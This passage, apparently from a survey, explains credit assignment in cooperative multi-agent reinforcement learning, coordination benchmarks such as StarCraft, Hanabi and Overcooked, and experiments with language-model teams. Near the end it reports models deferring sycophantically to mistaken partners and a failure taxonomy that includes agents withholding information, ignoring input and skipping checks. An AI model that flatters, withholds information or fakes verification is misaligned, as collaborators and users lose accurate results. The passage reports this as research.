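The main drawback is that the method requires knowing *G* for an event that never happened. Each step needs up to *n* extra evaluations, and if actions have lasting effects, a simulator must also replay what follows. Sunehag and colleagues considered the method impractical for this reason. The method is easy to use when the reward is a known formula. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a task in which agents spread out over landmarks and the team loses reward for each landmark's distance to the nearest agent. If one agent stands 1 metre from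 a landmark and the next nearest is 3 metres away, removing the first would lower the reward by 2, so its credit is 2. An agent that is not the nearest to any landmark gets 0.

### Why not score each agent on its own output?

Individual output is much easier to measure, and Du and colleagues note that agents learn more easily from individual rewards. But such rewards can put team-mates in conflict. Sunehag and colleagues' Checkers task is a good example, although they trained their agents on the team's total reward. Two players move on a grid where a wall of lemons stands in front of some apples. The sensitive player earns 10 for each apple it eats and −10 for each lemon, while its less sensitive partner earns 1 and −1. The table gives scores for two of the partner's possible actions, with standing still as the default.

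| What the less sensitive player does | Own output | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eats an apple that the sensitive player would have eaten | 1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Eats a lemon that blocks the sensitive player's way to an apple | −1 | (−1 + 10) − 0 = 9 |

In the second row, the team would get 0 without the partner's help, whether the sensitive player left the apple alone or ate the lemon first. When each player learns from its own output, both signs are reversed, so the less sensitive player would take the apples and avoid the lemons, the opposite of what the team needs.

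Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem in a grid world where one agent may have to stand on a button to open a door for another. Each agent had its own list of places to visit, and the team earned 1 only when all the lists were complete. Rewarding agents simply for their own lists, they write, "prevents cooperation". They kept the team reward and gave each agent an additional one based on a potential Φᵢ, which is 1 once its list is complete and 0 before that:

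γΦᵢ(next state) − Φᵢ(current state).

An agent gets γ for finishing its list and then loses 1 − γ on every later step. If the episode continues long enough, the discounted losses cancel the bonus, so the agent gets an early sign of progress without a lasting reason to put its own list first. Over five training runs with teams of two and four, none of the policies escaped poor solutions without this addition. Agents trained with it learned to help. In one game, an agent with nothing on its own list held a door open so that its partner could take a shorter route.

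### Adding up individual values

Sunehag and colleagues wanted a signal for each agent that the algorithm could learn from the team reward alone. Their method, value decomposition, assumes that the value of a joint action is roughly a sum:

*Q*(**h**, **a**) ≈ *Q*₁(*h*₁, *a*₁) + … + *Q*ₙ(*h*ₙ, *a*ₙ),

where *h*ᵢ is what agent *i* has observed and done so far. Training adjusts the individual values until their sum predicts the team's return. Agent 1's value depends only on agent 1's history and action, so over many episodes it can absorb only the part of the return that these help to predict. The main cost is centralised training. Afterwards each agent can act alone, because if every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the sum is also at its highest.

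The original experiments covered seven two-player tasks on small grids, where each agent saw only a few squares around it. The researchers ran each method ten times per task, for 50,000 episodes. Agents with value decomposition did much better than independent learners and central controllers. In one task, the team earned a reward of 3 for picking up an item and 5 for delivering it. When an agent was about to deliver, its own value rose sharply while its partner's stayed almost flat, even though the reward went to both.

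However, value decomposition did not always prevent laziness. In the hardest version of the delivery task, which had a single narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless the two shared network weights. Sharing weights caused problems in Checkers, where one player's rewards are ten times the other's.

Assuming a sum also works less well when an action's value depends strongly on the partner. We can work out the best additive fit for the climbing game by hand. If both agents choose at random, the least-squares fit for each cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average of −3.44. For (*c*, *c*), that gives 1.67 + 3.67 + 3.44 = 8.78. Each cell below shows the true reward, followed by an arrow and the fitted reward.

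| | Agent 2: *a* | Agent 2: *b* | Agent 2: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: *a*** | 11 → −9.22 | −30 → −10.56 | 0 → 0.78 |
| **Agent 1: *b*** | −30 → −8.56 | 7 → −9.89 | 6 → 1.44 |
| **Agent 1: *c*** | 0 → −1.22 | 0 → −2.56 | 5 → 8.78 |

Agents that act on these values choose (*c*, *c*) and earn 5 instead of the 11 available from (*a*, *a*). An additive table could rank (*a*, *a*) first, but this one must also fit two penalties of −30, partly by lowering the value of *a* for both agents.

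### A monotonic mix

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the sum with a more flexible function *f* that also takes the state into account:

*Q*(*s*, **a**) = *f*(*Q*₁, …, *Q*ₙ; *s*), with ∂*f*/∂*Q*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent.

Under this condition, raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Each agent can still pick its own best action, and the team's value will be at its maximum. This requires an additional network that learns how to mix the values, but the agents need it only during training.

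QMIX can represent some kinds of teamwork that a sum of per-agent values cannot. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both lift a crate and 0 otherwise. If they act at random, the additive fit predicts 7.5 when both lift, 2.5 when one does and −2.5 when neither does. A monotonic mix can match the rewards exactly, for example with 10 × *Q*₁ × *Q*₂, where each *Q* is 1 for lifting and 0 for waiting.

A monotonic mix still cannot represent the climbing game's rewards, because it has to rank Agent 1's actions the same way whatever Agent 2 does. If Agent 2 plays *a*, the team gets 11 when Agent 1 plays *a* and −30 when Agent 1 plays *b*. If Agent 2 plays *b*, the better choice for Agent 1 is *b*, which gives the team 7 rather than −30. Tao and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, is meant to overcome this limit.

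### A counterfactual baseline

COMA, which Foerster and colleagues also published in 2018, adapts the difference reward to policy-gradient learning. It replaces the simulator with a critic, a network that learns to predict the return *Q*(*s*, **a**) of any joint action. It replaces the fixed default with an average over what agent *i*'s own policy might have done:

Advᵢ(*s*, **a**) = *Q*(*s*, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(*a*ᵢ′) *Q*(*s*, (*a*ᵢ′, **a**₋ᵢ)),

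where πᵢ(*a*ᵢ′) is the probability that agent *i* would have chosen *a*ᵢ′, given what it observed.

The lifting game from the first section shows how this divides the blame. Suppose each robot lifts half the time, and Robot 1 lifts while Robot 2 waits, for a reward of −10. With Robot 2 waiting, the team earns −10 if Robot 1 lifts and 0 if it waits, an average of −5, so Robot 1's advantage is −10 − (−5) = −5. With Robot 1 lifting, the team earns 10 if Robot 2 lifts and −10 if it waits, an average of 0, so Robot 2's advantage is −10. Robot 2 gets the stronger correction because lifting would have earned the team 10. A shared advantage would be −7.5 for both.

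COMA doesn't need a simulator, but its credit assignment is only as accurate as its critic. The critic must estimate the value of joint actions that the team has rarely tried, and the number of these grows with the team. COMA must also evaluate every action available to each agent, which is easy with two actions but impossible when an action is a paragraph of text.

### Sharing credit among coalitions

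Difference rewards need not add up to the team's reward. Suppose three robots lift a table that two could manage, and the team earns 10. Removing any one robot leaves the team's reward at 10, so each gets a difference reward of 0. If only two lift, removing either one drops the team's reward to 0, so each gets 10 and their difference rewards total 20. Difference rewards are right for deciding what one robot should change, but they are an odd way to divide credit for the 10 among the robots.

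The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the total exactly. Let *v*(*C*) be what a group *C* of agents could earn. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, and average how much agent *i* adds over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*) ],

where the sum runs over all groups *C* that do not include *i*. Each of the three robots gets 10/3. Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built several learning algorithms on this rule. He lists four properties that make it fair: the credits add up to the total, an agent that adds nothing gets nothing, larger contributions earn more, and interchangeable agents get the same.

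A fair share of the team reward can still favor the wrong action. Suppose Agent 1 chooses between *x*, which earns 0 alone and 10 with its partner, and *y*, which earns 8 alone and 9 with its partner, while the partner alone earns 0. The team does better with *x*, but Agent 1's Shapley value is higher for *y*, at (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, than for *x*, at (0 + 10)/2 = 5. This is because the Shapley value gives half its weight to a hypothetical case in which the partner is absent. A difference reward with the agent's absence as the default ranks the actions correctly, giving 10 for *x* and 9 for *y*.

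Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, use another idea from the same theory. For each group *C*, they estimate how much better than usual the team would do if the group took its sampled actions and everyone else followed their current policies. Call this *v*(*C*). They then choose credits that add up to the whole team's advantage and satisfy

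Σ creditᵢ (over *i* in *C*) ≥ *v*(*C*) − ε for every group *C*,

with the slack ε as small as possible and a further term that discourages very uneven shares. The core is the set of credits that satisfy these conditions with ε = 0, and it may be empty.

In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, three agents try a joint action that turns out 2 worse than usual. The actions of Agents 2 and 3 would have turned out 5 better than usual if Agent 1 had behaved normally. The table shows each agent's credit under three rules. The core-based row is their solution with ε = 4, and the Shapley row follows from the group values in the same example.

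| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents 2 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Shapley value | −1.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Core-based | −4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the core-based credits make the pair more likely to repeat what they did. Ji and colleagues tested the method on random reward tables with one best outcome, several lesser ones, and penalties in between. The method learned faster and got more reward than those they compared it with, and it also did well in simulated battles, football and robot control.

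Both rules need much more computation as teams grow, because *n* agents form 2ⁿ groups, which is 1,024 for ten agents and over a billion for thirty. Researchers therefore sample groups instead of evaluating them all. Ji and colleagues usually used about half the possible groups, and in a test with five agents, 10 or 15 groups out of 30 still gave competitive results. The group values come from a learned critic, so they share COMA's weakness. To guard against overestimates, Ji and colleagues trained two critics and used the lower value.

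### Training teams of language models

The simplest option is to leave the reward undivided, and the largest recent test of it went better than the 1/√*n* calculation might suggest. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained one language model to play every role in a small organisation: a chief executive that can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. The return of a run is the sum of all the rewards that any agent triggers:

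*R* = Σₖ Σₜ *r*ₖ,ₜ,

over agents *k* and tokens *t* (a token is a word or part of a word). The training algorithm compares *R* with the returns of other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16, and applies the resulting advantage equally to every token that any agent wrote. A specialist whose work was useless gets the same signal as the one who solved the problem.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with improvement on 12 of them. But the team was small. With nine equal and independent contributors, the correlation between one agent's contribution and the team reward would be 1/3, compared with 0.1 for a hundred. Every agent also used the same weights, so all their experience improved one policy. Each update used a large batch, starting at 200 groups of runs and growing to as many as 900. Zarov and colleagues name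 three sources of noise that add to one another: runs of up to millions of tokens, several agents per run, and many kinds of task in each batch. They say it is unclear whether the approach would work for hundreds of agents. The gain shows that an undivided reward can train a team, but they did not compare this with training a single agent using the same computing power.

They point to precedents in simulated battles, where agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method on the team reward alone have performed as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment. Kimi K2.5's developers were more cautious. They trained only the main agent and froze its helpers, citing unclear credit and unstable training. This avoids the credit assignment problem, but the helpers cannot improve.

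*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) illustrates what an undivided reward can get wrong by applying three reward rules to the same run, in which two members report the same correct finding and a third makes only wrong claims. Rewarding individual success gives both reporters full credit for one discovery. The team reward gives the third member as much as the others. Shapley credit splits the credit for the finding between the two who reported it and counts each wrong claim against the member who made it.

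Filtering the team's signal is a correction that takes less computation. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent and the helpers that send it research reports. Because a successful run may include misleading reports and a failed one may include good evidence, the method judges how useful each report was. Helpful reports never receive a negative advantage from a failed run, harmful ones never receive a positive advantage from a successful run, and neutral ones keep the team's signal. Other methods leave the whole division of credit to a language model. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one in which a model reads the full record of a run and assesses each agent's contribution, and another in which a model writes a program to calculate the credits. These methods produce judgements quickly, but they don't rerun the task to check what would have happened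 if an agent had acted differently.

Teams that communicate only in text can often be rerun from an earlier point. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) go back to where an agent wrote a message, substitute another message the agent might have written, and let the rest of the team finish the task. They do this several times for each of several alternatives. The credit for a message is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives. This is another difference reward, computed from real continuations instead of a simulator or critic.

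They checked this credit against a version with 16 continuations per message. With four continuations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate 16-continuation rankings. A critic trained on the same runs had a correlation of only 0.29. They also used the credit to train a team of two agents, one that plans and one that solves. Averaged over five training runs, the team scored 8.28 percentage points higher on a set of mathematics problems than the better of the two rival methods.

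Their analysis also matters for choosing a default. A common shortcut is to delete an agent's message and measure how much worse the team does. If later agents would have read that message, deleting it puts them in a situation they would not normally encounter. This shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, so the agent's own messages keep the same ranking, as the algebra of difference rewards implies. But the shift varies from one point to another, so the scores can mislead anyone who uses them to compare agents.

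The noise in each credit depends on the number of reruns at that point, not on the number of agents, but the total number of reruns grows with the length of the task. With four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative, a task with ten messages needs 160 partial reruns. Eight reruns in total for a task with five messages would not be enough to compare even two alternatives at each point. The method also requires a record of everything that affects the outcome. If an agent has sent an email or changed an outside database, restoring the text does not undo that, and the credit is no longer exact.

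*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also applies Shapley credit to teams of language models, but the extra computation may not be worthwhile. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares equal shares, difference rewards and an approximate Shapley value for agents that discuss a problem over several turns. Difference rewards did better than Shapley credit, which tended to favour turns that reviewed others' work or built agreement but had little effect on the decisive steps. Difference rewards identified those steps more clearly and needed one counterfactual per agent.

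## Benchmarks and unfamiliar partners: whether learned teamwork generalises

Researchers compare team-learning methods mainly by their scores in a few simulated games. Three of the most widely used are the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, Hanabi and Overcooked. In each, the whole team receives one reward, and agents usually play with their training partners.

### What the three games involve

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. A team of units fights enemies controlled by the game. A separate agent controls each unit on the team and sees only what is within that unit's range. The 14 battles call for different tactics. In one, three long-range units must keep retreating and firing to stay clear of five close-range attackers. In another, six units must block a narrow corridor before 24 enemies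 surround them.

Hanabi is a card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are scarce, so good players also consider why their partner chose a particular hint. Playing a wrong card takes one of the team's three lives.

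In Overcooked, cooks share a small kitchen and earn a reward for each dish they deliver. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. In the original version, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information.

### Independent learners in StarCraft

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that centralised training did not beat independent learning in StarCraft. Researchers had expected it to, because independent learners have no convergence guarantee and did badly in the climbing game. The team trained each agent with PPO, a policy-gradient method that discourages any single update from changing an action's probability by more than about 20%. Each agent estimated values from its own observations only. The table compares the median win rates of these independent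 learners with published results for MAPPO, a version of PPO whose value estimates use the full state during training.

| Battle | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Six units in a corridor against 24 | 80% | 0% |
| Six units against eight | 60% | 9% |
| Eight units against nine | 90% | 80% |
| Three units against three | 100% | 100% |

Independent PPO also beat QMIX on the three hard battles. Its agents shared network weights, so they were not fully independent. The limit on each update seems to matter a great deal, because performance collapsed without it and lowering the learning rate did not restore performance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the limit protects agents from some of the nonstationarity that arises as their partners learn.

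They also suggest that a battle breaks one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. In a separate test, they showed that independent PPO can still settle on a suboptimal joint action in the climbing game, but these battles do not seem to pose that problem.

### Winning without looking

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much the agents in these battles needed to observe by training policies that received only the agent's identity number and the current time step. Such a policy can only replay a learned sequence of actions, perhaps with some randomness.

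On several maps these policies won as often as policies with normal observations, and on others they won less often but still did well. A team can succeed by memorising what to do because the original battles always start with the same units in the same places. Training failed to produce a good policy on only four maps. Three of these are the hard battles in the table above, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the independent learners' best results.

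Ellis and colleagues' redesign, SMACv2, randomised the units and their starting positions and gave each type of unit its true sight and attack range. Policies given only the time step then failed on every map. The best methods won about half their battles against equal forces and very few when outnumbered. Independent PPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, so the central information still helped little.

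In a further variant, private information matters more because only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure of seeing it later, and the others may never see it. The standard methods came close to solving some of these battles when team-mates could see every enemy as usual, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first agent was sure to. The Dec-POMDP theorems describe this difficulty, which the original benchmark had mostly left out.

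Both versions remain in use. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026), for example, reports results on five original maps and three new ones. SMACv2 randomises the battles, but *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it probably still lacks strong miscoordination patterns such as the relative overgeneralization seen in the climbing game.

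### What trained teams actually use

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended this kind of check to 37 scenarios. They trained agents with and without memory, ten times each, and tested whether memory raised the score. They also measured whether one agent's private history helped to predict another agent's actions better than that other agent's own history did alone. The table gives the number of scenarios in which each effect appeared. The StarCraft-style battles come from SMAX, a separate simulator modelled on the originals.

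| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raised the score | Partner's information helped predict actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft-style, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| StarCraft-style, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Memory helped in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. In every version of Overcooked, agents without memory did as well as agents with it, although in theory a team member may need to remember its whole history.

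These figures show what two standard algorithms learned, and a better algorithm might use memory where these did not. Hanabi is a likely case, because its figures of zero are hard to reconcile with the game's rules, and Tessera and colleagues say their algorithms failed to use memory well there.

An earlier experiment by the same group shows why a good score can be fragile. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), four agents repeatedly chose actions and predicted one another's choices, and were rewarded as a team for accurate predictions. Agents with observations and memory scored 9.97. Agents with neither still scored 9.23, because they had settled into routines that their partners could predict without observing them. The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed rules, and the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.62. In another run, the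 learners trained from the start with partners whose cycles of actions began at a random point. Those with memory learned to watch and predict their partners, while those without observations failed.

### The lever game

Cross-play tests whether teamwork survives a change of partner. For two separately trained pairs, A and B, the score is

½ [*J*(A₁, B₂) + *J*(B₁, A₂)],

where *J* is the expected return and A₁ is the agent from pair A that plays the first role. Pair A's self-play score is *J*(A₁, A₂).

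Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simple game to illustrate how far the two scores can differ. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. The payoff is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

Suppose two agents are rewarded only if they choose the same lever, and nine levers give 1.0 while a tenth gives 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the 1.0 levers and earns 1.0 every time. A pair trained separately also settles on a 1.0 lever, but nothing distinguishes the nine from one another. When the pairs swap partners, the two agents have a 1 in 9 chance of choosing the same lever, so they earn 0.11 on average. An agent that chooses the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way. Self-play never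 leads to this choice, because a pair that trains together can always do better with a 1.0 lever.

A convention would solve this, but Hu and colleagues study agents whose designers have not agreed on one. In this setting, which they call zero-shot coordination, the designers may agree on a general training method but not on how to play a particular game, and their agents are then paired without having trained together.

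### Other-play

Their method, other-play, trains an agent to work with a partner that may have settled on any of several equivalent habits. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of reordering the nine 1.0 levers. Other-play looks for the joint policy that maximises

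E_φ [ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling.

1. Suppose both agents' policy is to pull a particular 1.0 lever.
2. A random reordering sends the partner to any of the nine 1.0 levers with equal probability, so this policy earns 1/9.
3. No reordering moves the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with that payoff. A policy of pulling it earns 0.9, so other-play selects it.

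The training program gives each agent its own random relabelling in every episode. In Hanabi, it shuffles the names of the five colours, so agents cannot build a private code in which "red" means "discard your first card".

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which Hu and colleagues assume is available. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They instead train a sequence of agents, each learning to play well with the one before it, and report competitive results in Hanabi without a list of symmetries. Other-play also assumes that the partner has prepared for strangers in the same way. When the options are indistinguishable, as with ten identical levers, it does no better than chance.

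### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed, which sets the chance events in training. The baseline was SAD, a strong self-play method. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
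| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about 24 out of 25 in self-play, so that score is almost useless for predicting how their agents will do with strangers. The SAD agents had the same reward, rules and training method, yet they lost most of their points when they changed partners. The shared reward had led different pairs to different conventions. In one mismatch, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

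Other-play removes only conventions that depend on specific colours. Agents can still learn to treat a hint of any colour as "play your fifth card", and Hu and colleagues found a pair that did.

Most cross-play tests use agents that differ only in their random seed, but agents built by two companies would also have different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by varying details of an other-play program for Yokai, another cooperative card game. They trained 176 agents with 22 versions of the program and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. At least for this method and game, the usual test is a fair substitute for testing agents from separately written programs, but it does not cover partners who learned in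 some other way, such as people.

### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. On matched decks, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three.

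The self-play agent in this test averaged 20.99 when paired with separately trained agents that differed only in their random seed. So even a good cross-play score did not ensure that it could play with people.

Work on ad hoc teamwork assumes that a partner may not have prepared to work with strangers. The standard example is a robot that joins an existing soccer team and has to learn during the game what its team-mates can do and how they play. In zero-shot coordination, by contrast, both sides have prepared for strangers, and Hu and colleagues' agents do not update their policies once play begins.

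Training with many kinds of partner can prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones. Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, first trains a varied group of agents by self-play and keeps early, less skilled versions of them. It then trains a new agent to work with the whole group. In the original Overcooked, people scored more with this agent than with one trained by self-play. Carroll and colleagues had earlier trained an agent with a model of human play, which also did better with people than self-play agents did.

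These gains in Overcooked are harder to interpret. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) traced most failures with new partners in the original game to situations the agents had never met in training. An agent might fail because its partner has left an onion in an unusual place, even though their conventions don't conflict. Training with varied partners would help simply by exposing the agent to more situations. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the game was unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their new version adds chance events and gives the cooks different information, and some of its kitchens require the cooks to invent a signal while they play.

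Agents can also prepare for unfamiliar partners by training on records of human games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared Hanabi agents trained with human data to experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The agents outscored the experts when playing with a varied set of human partners. The experts kept a clear lead when they played with other experts, though each of these groups played few games. Even skilled people find it hard to play with strangers, and many advanced players prefer partners they can discuss strategy with.

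Trials with human partners are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained bots on a large set of human Hanabi games to stand in for people. Researchers can train their own agents on 3,079 human games and test them against these bots online.

### Language models as strangers

Language models are trained on human text before they play any of these games, so they might already share the conventions that other agents lack. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess adds 10 to the team's reward and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which doesn't affect the reward, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself,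 which subtracts 5.

If Alice and Bob have agreed on a code, they earn 10 every time by using the light. If they are equally likely to read it in the same or opposite ways, they average 0. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so it is the better choice for strangers. When Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob, Gemini took "on" to usually mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to naturally mean dog. Other models tried alphabetical order, which can work when a designer fixes the rule in advance. But the order depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English, while "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

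GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. A short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently, and reduced failures in five games for GPT-5.2 and six for Grok. But in games where the agents had to form a convention as they played, the instruction made them too cautious to try.

Most of these models were about a year old when the paper appeared, and newer ones gave mixed results in the cat and dog game. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

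Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, got much better results with a different design and the latest models. They gave a model the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would play it well with unknown partners. The model could test its program only against itself. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt, and the finished programs played without further help from the model. The table shows average returns in three OvercookedV2 kitchens, with self-play first and cross-play second. Negative returns mean penalties outweighed rewards.

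| Method | Simple cooking task | Task with information to check | Task that needs a new signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Other-play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22 / 1 | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

The programs scored almost as well with new partners, and programs written by different companies' models also worked together. Greater ability alone does not explain this; the models also had to be told that their programs would play with unfamiliar partners. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

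They may also have drawn on knowledge they shared from training. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the benchmark's six kitchens, and the programs also did well in two new ones.

Hanabi shows more clearly what a convention adds. Chirra and colleagues tested agents by pairing them with the bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows published conventions popular with human players. Off-belief learning, one of the strongest earlier methods, avoids private codes by training agents to interpret each action as if it came from a fixed reference policy.

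| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

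Off-belief learning scored almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, but only 5.19 with Will-Hanabi. Its agents were compatible with one another but could not follow a convention they had never learned. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the conventions in writing raised its program's score with Will-Hanabi from 14.87 to 20.25. The program's score with the other bots fell slightly, from 19.34 to 18.17, perhaps because those bots were trained on games by people who did not all follow the conventions.

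The network in the last row combines both approaches. It learned from self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the moves of a program that followed the written conventions. It scored highest with both kinds of bot. The bots are only stand-ins for people, and Chirra and colleagues caution that the results do not show safe or effective coordination with them in real settings.

### Two countries' rules of the road

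Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe a simulation in which conflicting driving conventions could lead to deaths. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene to both models, and each model then chose what its car would do.

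The tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for untuned models. Both drivers shared the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each followed a rule that works where everyone else follows it too.

The researchers built the conflict into the training, so the 77.5% is not an estimate of how often real cars would fail. Comparing tuned with untuned models also doesn't separate the effect of conflicting rules from any harm done by the tuning itself. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 Vision from 2023, and current models would probably understand the scenes better. But even a driver who understands the scene perfectly needs a cue to which rule the other car will follow, such as the country they are in or a message between the cars.

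## Experiments with language-model agents given a common task

A developer who has several language models work on one program usually gives them all the same written goal. A shared instruction works differently from a shared reward. In most of the experiments described so far, the reward from each outcome adjusted the agents' policies until they settled on some joint behaviour. Most language-model agents learned their behaviour in earlier training, largely by learning to help one user at a time, and a prompt asking them to cooperate does not retrain them.

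Some of those habits can hinder teamwork. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Collaboration Gap* that the simplest way to connect two models is to pass each one's messages to the other as if a user had written them. Some models have learned to be too agreeable with users, so they may also defer to a mistaken partner.

The task is still fully cooperative if researchers score only the pair's joint answer, because both agents then have the same payoff, whether or not either learned from it. Such experiments can show whether a team uses its members' information well. They reveal less about the climbing game's traps or about credit assignment, which depend on how learners respond to reward. The agents also may not reach an equilibrium, because a model that isn't maximising the score may stick with its action even when changing it, with the other agent's action fixed, would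 raise the score.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of language-model teams working on tasks that included programming, mathematics and general questions, and classified the failures. The teams ran on seven frameworks, which are software packages that assign roles to models and pass messages between them. ChatDev, for example, organises its agents like a small software company. Human annotators tested the failure categories and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model then labelled the full collection.

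| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | about 32% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
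| Task verification | about 24% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Many of these failures can also occur when an agent works alone. It can disobey its task instructions, repeat a step or stop too soon. The two groups that contain such failures account for about two-thirds of the total.

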